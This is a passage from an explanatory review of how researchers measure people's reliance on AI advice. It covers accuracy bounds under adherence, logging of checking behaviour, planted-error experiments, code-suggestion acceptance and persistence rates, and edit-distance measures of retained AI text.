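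Ordinary people can close part of that gap. The same paper simulates a procedure in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people advice, but it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

One of the ten datasets comes from an experiment on detecting deepfake videos, which Guo and colleagues analyzed in 2025. They calculated how much an ideal decision-maker who knew a given set of judgments could improve on a fixed guess. The decision-maker could achieve about 65% of the possible improvement using the AI's predictions, about 15% using unaided people's judgments, and only about 30% using the judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions. Much of the useful information in the predictions therefore never reached the final decisions.

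### How the amount of reliance limits accuracy

An analysis that began at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology shows how much can be worked out without a first answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider two-option tasks in which the advice is visible from the start. They use "adherence" for the share of all AI recommendations that the person follows, which is the agreement fraction. Their equations imply that

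final accuracy = AI accuracy + wrong advice overridden − right advice overridden

with each term as a share of all decisions. If an AI is right 70 times in 100 and a person overrides it 10 times, the person ends with at most 80 right answers (if all 10 overrides correct a mistake) and at least 60 (if all 10 introduce one). The table gives the range for other levels of adherence to the same AI.

| Adherence | Lowest accuracy | Expected accuracy if the person can't tell right from wrong advice | Highest accuracy |
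|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 42% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If an AI is right 70% of the time, a person who follows it less than 40% of the time can't be more accurate than the AI, however well they choose when to follow it. This threshold is twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%, so for an AI that is right 90% of the time, it is 80%.

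The third column shows why an intervention can raise accuracy without improving anyone's judgment. If an explanation persuades people to follow the AI 90% of the time instead of 50%, their expected accuracy rises from 50% to 66%, even if they can't tell when the AI is wrong. Accuracy rises in the same way with any AI that is right more than half the time.

Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary interventions that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow 30% of the advice, and all the advice they follow is correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and all the advice they reject is correct. For its level of adherence, the first group chooses which advice to follow as well as possible and the second as badly as possible, but a researcher who reported only accuracy would call the interventions equally effective.

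*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this in an experiment with 240 people. Participants judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed the photographs and the specifications separately, then combined the two assessments into its advice. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the separate assessments. Seeing them made people follow the advice more when the two assessments agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but made no difference when they disagreed.

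The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement gave no information about whether to follow its advice. With an AI that accurate, following more advice indiscriminately still tends to improve results. Outside the experiment, agreement between two sources is often a good sign, so the participants may have been acting sensibly given what they knew.

Schoeffer and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. People who saw static explanations followed the AI's advice in 86% of cases and were right in 61.5%. Their overrides corrected the AI in about 4% of all decisions and introduced an error in 10%, so they would have been right more often if they had always followed its advice.

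These people over-relied by Schoeffer and colleagues' definition, because they followed the AI more often than it was right. Schoeffer and colleagues reason that perfect accuracy is possible only when adherence equals the AI's accuracy. But perfect accuracy also requires perfect judgment of the advice, and people who cannot judge the advice at all do best by always following it. Groups A and B in the 100-decision example agree with the AI 84% of the time, and the AI is right 80% of the time, so both over-rely by this definition. But both under-rely in the framework of Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, whichever column of the earlier table applies. A report that people "over-relied" on an AI is therefore hard to use unless the reader knows which definition it follows.

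### What the analyst has to know

Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker is fair only if they had the information to act like one. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the task had a correct answer and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to identify the best decision.

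Their example of missing information is an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants learn how accurate an AI is at predicting delays and how confident it is in each prediction, but not how often flights are delayed. Even a perfectly rational person couldn't work out the chance of a delay, so the study's researchers would have no basis for calling the participants' choices biased.

Hullman and colleagues answer the objection that people aren't rational by saying that the ideal is a reference point and doesn't have to describe how anyone thinks. The ideal also helps to locate mistakes. People may start with the wrong expectations, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or choose badly given what they believe. Each of these mistakes calls for a different remedy.

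The analyst also has to know the payoffs. In the 100-decision example, suppose that following a wrong AI answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Someone who sees only the two answers should then never follow the AI in a disagreement, because 10 mistakes of the first kind do more harm than 30 of the second. The ideal reliance level drops from 100% to zero, and group A's 60% changes from under-reliance to over-reliance.

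Experimenters can set the payoffs, but only seven of the 39 studies clearly used the same rule to reward participants and to analyze their answers. At work, the consequences of a mistake may differ between users, and the analyst may not know them. When the payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest testing whether one AI's predictions are more useful than another's under a family of scoring rules. This test can help in choosing an AI, but it can't establish how often a particular user should have followed it.

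Numerical estimates don't fit the 2024 framework well either, because people can choose a figure between their own and the AI's, while the ideal decision-maker has to pick one or the other. A payoff that counts only right answers also leaves out the time people spend checking, so it can't be used to determine how much checking is worthwhile.

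## Checking behavior and planted errors

A record of final answers doesn't show whether people checked the AI's output by opening a source, searching the web or running a suggested program. Researchers therefore also log what people do between receiving an output and acting on it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), for example, records participants' answers, how long they took, and whether they followed the AI's links or searched the internet independently. Participants also reported which resources they had used.

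### What each trace can mean

| Recorded action | What it may indicate | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a source the AI cited | Checking a claim | Interest in the topic, or a click without any reading |
| Asking a follow-up question | Doubt about the answer | An unclear answer, or a wish to know more |
| Searching in another window | Looking for independent evidence | Work on another part of the task, or a personal message |
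| Pausing before acting | Careful reading | Slow reading, distraction or a hard task |
| Pasting long passages unchanged | Accepting text without review | Reviewing the text before copying it |
| Running code | Testing a suggestion | Testing one's own code |

An action missing from the log is just as ambiguous. Someone who opens no source may have accepted the answer blindly, known it already or looked it up on a phone. The spacecraft simulation described earlier avoided much of this by hiding each reading until someone clicked on it, but users of an AI assistant can usually find information in many places.

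### Source links and follow-up questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. Participants agreed with the engine less often when it expressed doubt in the first person, but they rarely opened the links it provided.

A follow-up study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), tested the effect of links directly. In an online experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a prewritten answer from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, half included an explanation and half included three links, in every combination. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages. The researchers asked participants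 not to search the web, so the log can't show how many would have.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Opened a source, AI right | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Opened a source, AI wrong | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |
| Wanted to ask more, AI right | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
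| Wanted to ask more, AI wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

Participants opened a source in about 26% of the cases where one was available. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened one every time. Participants were no more likely to open a source when the AI was wrong, so clicking seems to have been more of a personal habit than a response to suspicious answers.

When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. This difference may overstate the benefit of clicking, because participants chose whether to click, and careful people may both click more and read more closely. The study assigned links to answers at random, so the fall in agreement with wrong answers, from 78.2% without links to 68.2% with them, is better evidence that sources help.

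They also spent about twice as long on each question (2.11 minutes versus 1.08). Every participant received $3.75 however well they did, so those who never clicked may have seen no reason to spend the extra minute.

Participants could write a follow-up question, although Theta never replied. Giving them an explanation without sources greatly reduced the share who wanted to ask more, and those participants were no more likely to question a wrong answer than a right one. Participants asked more questions about wrong answers only when they had sources. The number of follow-up questions therefore partly measures how complete an answer seems.

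Being watched may also change how much people check. Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud over video while they answered questions with ChatGPT. These participants opened sources in 30 of the 47 cases (64%) where ChatGPT supplied them, more than double the online rate. Some had asked for the sources, which may also have contributed to the higher rate.

People may check answers more often when checking is more convenient. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which 477 people each asked a health chatbot a question and received false information. When participants had an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, nearly half used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and a warning icon alone did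 not lower it. The results from people who had to click the button to proceed are more informative, because those who chose to click may have been more skeptical to begin with.

### The logic of planting a mistake

Researchers can tell whether a missing check mattered only if they know where the output was wrong. This is easy for a quiz with fixed answers, but a travel plan or a summary has no complete answer key. Researchers can instead plant errors by changing a price, a fact or a line of code, then look for the altered version in what the person submits. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend such studies for language models, where users can mistake fluent writing for accuracy.

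When researchers plant errors in AI output, they need to know the correct answer only for the passages they changed, and they can give every participant the same errors. But counting the planted errors that participants leave in measures only overreliance. A person who deletes everything the AI wrote would get a perfect score, so researchers also have to record how much correct material people reject. The count also excludes any mistakes the model made on its own.

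### Misinformation in three everyday tasks

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined planted errors with a record of mouse and keyboard activity. The 77 participants, recruited from two universities, worked on their own computers with the task on one side of the screen and a GPT-4 chatbot on the other. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deleting and pauses of more than three seconds.

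Each participant did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

- **Quiz.** Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival, once with the chatbot and once without, in a desert and on the moon. The chatbot defended a false ranking. It put matches third on the moon, for example, where experts put them last because there is no oxygen to burn.
- **Summary.** Participants summarized a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts, such as that sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of "particulates".
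- **Trip.** Participants planned a visit to Copenhagen. The researchers prepared 20 false details, including wrong admission prices and places that aren't in the city.

For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of all planted errors that appeared in the person's final text. For the quiz, it was how much further the person's ranking was from the experts' ranking with the chatbot than without it. This difference was then rescaled so that the lowest participant scored 0 and the highest scored 1.

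To look for patterns, Liu and colleagues cut each log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and converted every action into a list of 37 numbers. A neural network compressed each window into a short code, and a clustering algorithm grouped windows with similar codes into 154 clusters. The researchers kept 54 whose overreliance scores were similar in the data used to form the clusters and in data held back for testing. Of these, 18 had significantly high or low overreliance. The researchers described five patterns from these 18 clusters.

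| Behavior | Task | With high overreliance | With low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterward |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Not found | Scrolling and pausing on the task page near the start |
| Consulting the chatbot's answer | Quiz | Returning to it for each item, with three or four switches in 10 seconds | Reading it, then ranking several items in a row |
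| Finding and editing text | Summary | Rapid scrolling, then copying or pasting a long passage | Precise clicks and small edits |
| Hesitating before a question | Quiz | A long pause, then typing and rewriting a message to the chatbot | Not found |

The last pattern is the most surprising because pausing and asking follow-up questions look like checking. One participant reported disagreeing with the chatbot and discussing the reasons until "it convinced me". The researchers had instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors, so questioning it gave people more arguments for the wrong answer. A chatbot that corrected itself when challenged might have produced the opposite result.

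Liu and colleagues interpret this pattern as people sensing a problem but failing to look for outside evidence. However, the quiz rules excluded outside sources, so participants could consult only the chatbot. The pattern also comes from only nine people.

The scoring method partly creates the link between pasting and overreliance. Someone who pastes a paragraph with three planted errors starts with three errors in their text, while someone who writes their own starts with none. The link is still useful for spotting risky sessions, but it isn't independent evidence that people who paste more check less.

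The scores also combine how many errors participants encountered with how well they detected them. In the trip task, the chatbot gave its false details when participants asked about the relevant topics. If someone's questions bring up only eight of the 20 errors and they keep six, their score is 30%, although they missed 75% of the errors they saw.

Each window also gets the person's score for the whole task. A 10-second stretch of scrolling can therefore belong to a high-overreliance cluster even if it had nothing to do with the errors. A new window starts every second, so neighboring windows are nearly identical and a large cluster may represent few people.

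Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behavior. They told participants to use the chatbot and set the difficulty so that people would need it to finish in time. They also say they have too little data to build a predictive model. They suggest that software could highlight names and numbers when someone pastes repeatedly, which still seems reasonable because an unnecessary highlight does little harm.

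### Misleading code suggestions

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, planted errors in single lines of code. Their tool, Clover, works like commercial code-completion products. It suggests a line when the programmer pauses, and the programmer can press tab to accept it. Some suggestions were attention checks that contradicted what the student was trying to do, such as a line that reduces a counter when the program needs to increase it.

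The researchers analyzed data from 55 students in an introductory Java course, who had an hour to solve a standard exercise. A student failed an attention check by accepting the suggested line without immediately changing or deleting it. Clover also logged how often students ran their code and their dwell time, which is the time between a suggestion appearing and the student's next action.

On average, students saw about 73 suggestions. They ignored 36, accepted 18 unchanged, and accepted another 18 but immediately edited them. Counting every press of the tab key as an acceptance would therefore give roughly twice as many acceptances as counting only the suggestions that students left unchanged.

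| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Rate of accepting by tab, failed checks | 0.73 |
| Dwell time, failed checks | −0.26 |
| Dwell time, tests passed | −0.17 |
| Number of runs, tests passed | 0.26 |
| Number of runs, dwell time | −0.47 |
| Failed checks, tests passed | −0.17 |

With 55 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the correlations between accepting by tab and failed checks, and between running code and dwell time, clearly reach that size. According to the paper's discussion, longer dwell times went with slightly better performance, but the reported correlation is negative.

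The figure of 0.73 is less impressive than it looks, because students fail a check by accepting a misleading suggestion. A student who accepts every suggestion will fail every check, and one who accepts none will pass them all, regardless of how well they understand the code. To measure judgment, researchers would need to compare each student's acceptance rates for misleading and ordinary suggestions, as in the signal detection approach described earlier.

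Dwell time has several possible explanations. Suggestions appear when a student stops typing, so the student may be thinking about the program rather than reading the suggestion. Hutchison and colleagues add that an experienced programmer may recognize a bad line at once, while a novice spends longer trying to understand it.

Students who spent less time looking at suggestions ran their code more often. Some may have been accepting lines quickly and using the tests to find mistakes, which can be a sensible way to work. If such a student accepts a misleading line and fixes it five minutes later after a failed test, Clover still records a failed check. That may help explain why failing checks was only weakly related to the number of tests passed. Another reason could be that 22 students passed all 26 tests and few had intermediate scores, which left little variation to explain.

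### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In the experiments so far, people who were unsure still had to produce an answer, a text or a program. Outside the laboratory, they can often leave a field blank or ask a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to withhold an answer.

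In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated film. They could always decline to answer. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that was almost always wrong about these details. In Study 1, these participants queried the model live. In the later studies, they saw answers it had given earlier, and in Study 4 those answers appeared automatically. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

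| Study | Participants | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
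| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The effect was large in every study, whether or not people asked for the advice. In Study 2, access to the AI also raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake. Fewer people without AI declined to answer in that study than in the others, and the researchers suspected that asking about confidence had encouraged guessing. When they dropped the confidence question in Study 3, more people declined.

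Requiring an answer to every question would hide most of this effect. In Study 3, when no money was at stake, people working alone answered 28% of questions correctly, declined 32% and got 40% wrong. With the AI, the figures were 11%, 2% and 87%. Wrong answers therefore rose by 47 points, matching a 30-point fall in "I don't know" responses and a 17-point fall in correct answers. If people had been forced to guess instead of declining, most of their guesses would probably have been wrong, because the questions had no fixed options. Wrong answers would then have been close to 72% without the AI and 89% with it, a difference of only about 17 points.

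The usual reliance scores, RAIR, RSR and the switch fraction, all start from a person's first answer, so they have no category for someone who begins with "I don't know" and ends by giving the AI's wrong answer.

Participants overestimated this particular AI, but answering was reasonable given what they believed. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the change can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and nobody told them after each question whether they had been right. The researchers put the same questions to three leading models, which all failed on the hardest question but were frequently correct on the others, so someone used to such models had good reason to expect a useful answer. With money at stake, answering pays on average if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and participants with the AI reported an average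 confidence of 73.5.

The mistake still cost participants money. Under the payment rule, those with the AI in Study 2 lost an average of about six cents per question, compared with about one cent for those without it. The researchers didn't record whether people checked the advice elsewhere, so it isn't clear whether those who rejected it knew the answer, guessed or looked it up.

### How the choice of errors affects the result

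An overreliance rate based on planted errors depends on how easy the errors are to notice. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Researchers could therefore raise or lower the measured rate by changing the mix of errors.

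Liu and colleagues made their quiz errors hard to spot. After a pilot study with 54 people, they left in place the items that people had ranked much as the experts did, so that participants wouldn't quickly realize the chatbot was wrong. They moved the items that people had found harder to rank, which concentrated the false advice where participants were least able to correct it. The false claims in Liao and Sundar's experiment included a much more obvious one, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. A control group told to look for errors would show how many of them people can find when they try.

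Scoring can still be a problem when researchers plant the errors. Marcoccia and colleagues asked what vehicle a character drives and accepted "a car" as correct, because she drives a Toyota. A participant who copied the AI's suggestion, a Fiat 500, would have been marked wrong, but one who knew no more could have been marked right by answering "a car". In the trip task, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to detect which errors remained in people's plans, so those scores also depend on GPT-4's accuracy.

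Researchers usually plant more errors than users would normally see, since rare errors produce too little data. If 2% of Clover's suggestions had been misleading, each student would have seen only one or two. But as with RSR, frequent errors can make people more suspicious than usual. Someone who notices a wrong museum price may recheck every other price in the plan, so errors in the same document aren't independent tests of attention.

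The method also requires some deception. With an ethics board's approval, Hutchison and colleagues didn't warn students about the misleading suggestions, because a warning would have defeated the purpose. Liu and colleagues' consent statement said the study was about behavior during interaction with a language model and didn't mention errors. Kim and colleagues reminded participants at the end that some answers might have been inaccurate. In real work, researchers would also have to remove any planted error that a user missed before the error did harm, such as a false figure in a report or a command the user had approved for a coding agent.

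### When checking is worth the effort

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that little checking combined with high reliance may signal overreliance, even when other measures look good. Whether it does depends on what a check costs and what it is likely to prevent. On average, a check pays for itself if

error rate × chance that the check finds the error × cost of a missed error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds 80% of errors, and a missed error takes 30 minutes to repair. If one output in 50 is wrong, checking saves an average of about half a minute of repair time per output, which is less than the check takes. If half of the outputs are wrong, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, it saves 12 minutes. A person who checks everything in such an experiment and almost nothing at work may be behaving sensibly in both. But if a missed error at work would take ten hours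 to repair, checking would save nearly ten minutes per output even at the lower error rate, so skipping it would be a mistake.

People consult an AI at least somewhat less when mistakes cost them money. In Marcoccia and colleagues' third study, participants consulted the AI on an average of 5.27 of the six questions when mistakes cost nothing, and on 4.53 when each mistake cost them 10 cents.

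## Acceptance, persistence and edit distance for suggestions and drafts

The logs of coding and writing assistants rarely include a correct answer, but they record which suggestions users accept and often what users do to the text afterward. Analysts use these records to measure how often users accept the AI's text, how long they keep it and how much of it they change.

### From shown to still present

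GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer can press tab to insert a suggestion. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) counted how many suggestions Copilot showed to 2,047 developers over four weeks and how many the developers accepted. The researchers also checked what remained of the accepted text after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds.

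| Event | Average per developer | Share of suggestions shown | Share of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,872 | 100% | – |
| Accepted | 504 | 27% | 100% |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 18% | 65% |
| Unchanged after 120 seconds | 289 | 15% | 57% |
| Unchanged after 300 seconds | 262 | 14% | 52% |
| Unchanged after 600 seconds | 241 | 13% | 48% |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds | 434 | 23% | 86% |
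| Mostly unchanged after 600 seconds | 382 | 20% | 76% |

The acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown, was 27%. The persistence rate is the share of accepted suggestions that are still in the file, character for character, after a given time. A suggestion counts as mostly unchanged if its edit distance from the text now in the file is below 33%.

Developers changed about a third of accepted suggestions within 30 seconds, and only about another sixth over the next nine and a half minutes. Many of them probably accepted a suggestion intending to adjust it, as the students using Clover did with half of the lines they accepted. Persistence at ten minutes is harder to interpret, since the code may work, or the developer may not have run it yet or may be away from the computer. The same uncertainty applies over longer periods to code written by AI agents.

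### How edit distance works

The usual form of edit distance, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. A program finds it by filling in a table in which each cell holds the distance between the beginning of one text and the beginning of the other. This is the table for changing "noon" to "nine":

| | (nothing) | n | ni | nin | nine |
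|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| n | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| no | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| noo | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| noon | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

For each cell, the program takes the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus one (a deletion), the cell to the left plus one (an insertion), or the cell diagonally above and to the left, which is unchanged if the letters for that row and column match and increased by one if they differ (a substitution). The bottom right cell gives the distance between the whole words, which is 3.

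Suppose an assistant drafts "see you at noon" and the user changes it to "see you at nine". Three letters change, so the edit distance is 3. Divided by the draft's 15 characters, including spaces, it is 0.2. By this measure the draft is mostly unchanged, even though the user changed the meeting time.

Another user rewrites the draft as "meet me at 12". That takes 9 edits, a normalized edit distance of 0.6, so the draft no longer counts as mostly unchanged, although the appointment is the same.

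The result also depends on which length the analyst divides by. If the user extends the draft to "see you at noon, Anna", the distance is 6. Dividing by the draft's 15 characters gives 0.40, over the 33% limit. Dividing by the 21 characters of the longer text gives 0.29, under it. Dividing by the longer text keeps the result between 0 and 1, but dividing by the draft can give more than 1 if the user adds a lot.

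Analysts can also count edits in words. The change to "nine" then replaces one word in four (0.25) and the rewrite replaces three in four (0.75), so the ranking is still wrong. But a word-level comparison is readable, so an analyst can see that "noon" became "nine" and classify the edit as a change of fact.

Meaning-based distances usually convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Such a measure should place "meet me at 12" close to the draft, but it may also place "see you at nine" close to it, because both sentences arrange a meeting. A language model can make a more targeted comparison by checking whether each statement in one text has a match in the other, although the result then depends on what the model counts as a match.

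### Acceptance and perceived productivity

Ziegler and colleagues also asked the developers how productive they felt with Copilot, and compared the answers with the log. Acceptance rate correlated most strongly with perceived productivity, at 0.24. The best persistence measure, the share of shown suggestions that were still mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.23.

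That persistence measure is divided by the number of suggestions shown, so it largely reflects how many suggestions developers accepted. When the researchers divided by accepted suggestions instead, no persistence measure had a correlation above 0.07 with how productive developers felt, so whether they kept the accepted text was almost unrelated to perceived productivity. The researchers' explanation is that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the developer then rewrites much of it.

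The correlation of 0.24 between acceptance and perceived productivity accounts for only about 6% of the differences in how productive developers felt. It was also measured with an early model, and it doesn't show whether developers were right to accept the model's code. Even so, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company JetBrains, cites the result as showing that acceptance "strongly correlates" with perceived productivity.

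### What else moves an acceptance rate

A company can raise its acceptance rate without improving its suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of cutting each suggestion in half and showing the second half only after the user accepts the first. Suppose users accept 27 of 100 suggestions. After the change, they would see 100 first halves and 27 second halves. If they accepted all the second halves, the acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 43% (54 of 127), even though they had accepted the same code.

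Acceptance can also depend on when a suggestion appears. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) varied how long an assistant waited before showing one. Developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions with no delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay and 18.6% when the delay adapted to their recent behavior. Rejections without reading fell from 8.3% to 0.36%, but removing those rejections would have raised the original acceptance rate only to about 5.3%, so most of the increase must have another cause. Perhaps developers were more willing to consider a suggestion when they had already paused. They used the three versions one after another, so some of the increase could also come from growing used to the tool. Only nine developers used it regularly.

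Some developers accept more suggestions than others. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analyzed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Their model predicted, before a suggestion was shown, whether the developer would accept it, and was right 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Two of the most important predictors were the version of the developer's programming software and the share of suggestions the developer had recently accepted. A team's acceptance rate may therefore rise because developers who accept more suggestions have joined, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

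### Stricter acceptance and the share of code

Ansible Lightspeed, a service from Red Hat and IBM, writes instructions for setting up and managing computers. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) examined 62,099 suggestions made to 3,910 people who had used the service on more than one day. They accepted 40,938 of the suggestions (65.9%) but did not keep every one they accepted.

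| What users did after accepting | Suggestions | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Left the suggestion unedited | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Edited less than half of it | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Made a small edit that changed the module name | 306 | 0.7% |
| Edited half or more of it | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Deleted it | 7,436 | 18.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues count only the first two rows as "strong acceptance", which together make up 49.1% of all suggestions. Because a module is the component that carries out a task, they treat a change of module as a rejection, however few characters it involves. This avoids a weakness of plain edit distance, which would score a short but critical change as a minor edit, but someone must decide in advance which parts of a suggestion are critical.

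The researchers suspect that some users found the gray preview hard to read and pressed tab to accept suggestions so they could inspect them properly before deleting them. An ordinary acceptance rate would count this as reliance, even though these users had only begun to check the suggestions.

The stricter rule, strong acceptance, also misclassifies some suggestions. Users changed the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions, but in 346 of these they only shortened it, for example from "ansible.builtin.debug" to "debug". The shorter name refers to the same module, so the change is a matter of taste, but strong acceptance counts it as a rejection. Conversely, if a user corrects a dangerously wrong number in an otherwise good suggestion, the rule still counts the suggestion as strongly accepted.

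Lightspeed's 65.9% is not directly comparable with Copilot's 27%. Lightspeed makes a suggestion after the user writes a description of the task and presses enter, so the user has in effect asked for it. Copilot also makes suggestions while people are typing something else.

By 2026, JetBrains was using the ratio of completed code as its main measure, which is the number of characters inserted by code completion divided by all the characters written. If completion inserts 300 characters and the developer types 700, the ratio is 30%. The company also tracks the acceptance rate, which is about 30%, and the explicit cancel rate, which counts suggestions that users dismiss by pressing escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor. Typing past a suggestion doesn't count as canceling it.

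Acceptance rate and the ratio of completed code can move in opposite directions. De Moor and colleagues tested a filter that hides suggestions users are likely to reject. In randomized comparisons for three programming languages, the filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48% in relative terms. The ratio of completed code fell by 10% to 14%, but with only 157 to 278 users per language, none of these falls was statistically significant.

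A filter can easily raise the acceptance rate while reducing the number of accepted suggestions. Suppose users accept 30 of 100 suggestions, and a filter hides 40, including four that users would have accepted. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 43%, while the number of accepted suggestions falls from 30 to 26. Users see fewer useless suggestions but also get slightly less help. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the interruptions bothered them.

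Unlike the acceptance rate, the ratio of completed code gives long suggestions more weight than short ones. But it counts characters when completion inserts them, even if the developer later deletes them. A developer who accepts 200 characters, deletes them and types 200 of their own has a ratio of 50%, although none of the AI's code remains in the file.

### Retained text in consultants' work

Chatbots don't have an accept button for every passage, so researchers have to compare what the chatbot wrote with what the person submitted. An early example comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, published as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). About half of them completed 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and writing a press release. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some also had an overview of how to prompt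 it.

In their first analysis, the researchers calculated a score they called retainment:

retainment = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

The study compared each answer with every response the consultant had received from GPT-4 and scored its similarity to the closest one. The edit distance also counted swapping two neighboring characters as a single edit. A score of 1 means the consultant submitted a response unchanged. The score can understate copying, because an answer assembled from several responses may not closely resemble any of them.

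Most consultants kept much of the AI's text. The most common average score was about 0.87, which someone could get by changing a few words. Consultants who received the overview kept more than those who didn't, and people who kept more text generally received better grades.

The researchers warned against concluding that these consultants had stopped thinking. One person may paste GPT-4's first response without reading it, while another may spend 20 minutes correcting it through follow-up prompts before pasting the final version. Both score near 1, because the second person did the editing in the chat. A record of the prompts would help distinguish them.

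The other half of the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, a problem the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Without AI, 84.5% gave the right recommendation, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the overview. The difference between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10% level. The overview was associated with more copying and better grades on the shoe tasks, but with fewer right answers on the brand problem. The researchers calculated retainment only for the shoe tasks, so these results can't show that copying caused the mistakes. Still, high retention may go with good performance on one task and poor performance on another, even among similar people using the same model.

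### Replies to patients

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Edit distance is a common measure in this research, but researchers can calculate it only for drafts that clinicians start from. If clinicians discard the worst drafts and write their own replies, the average edit distance will make the drafts look better than they were.

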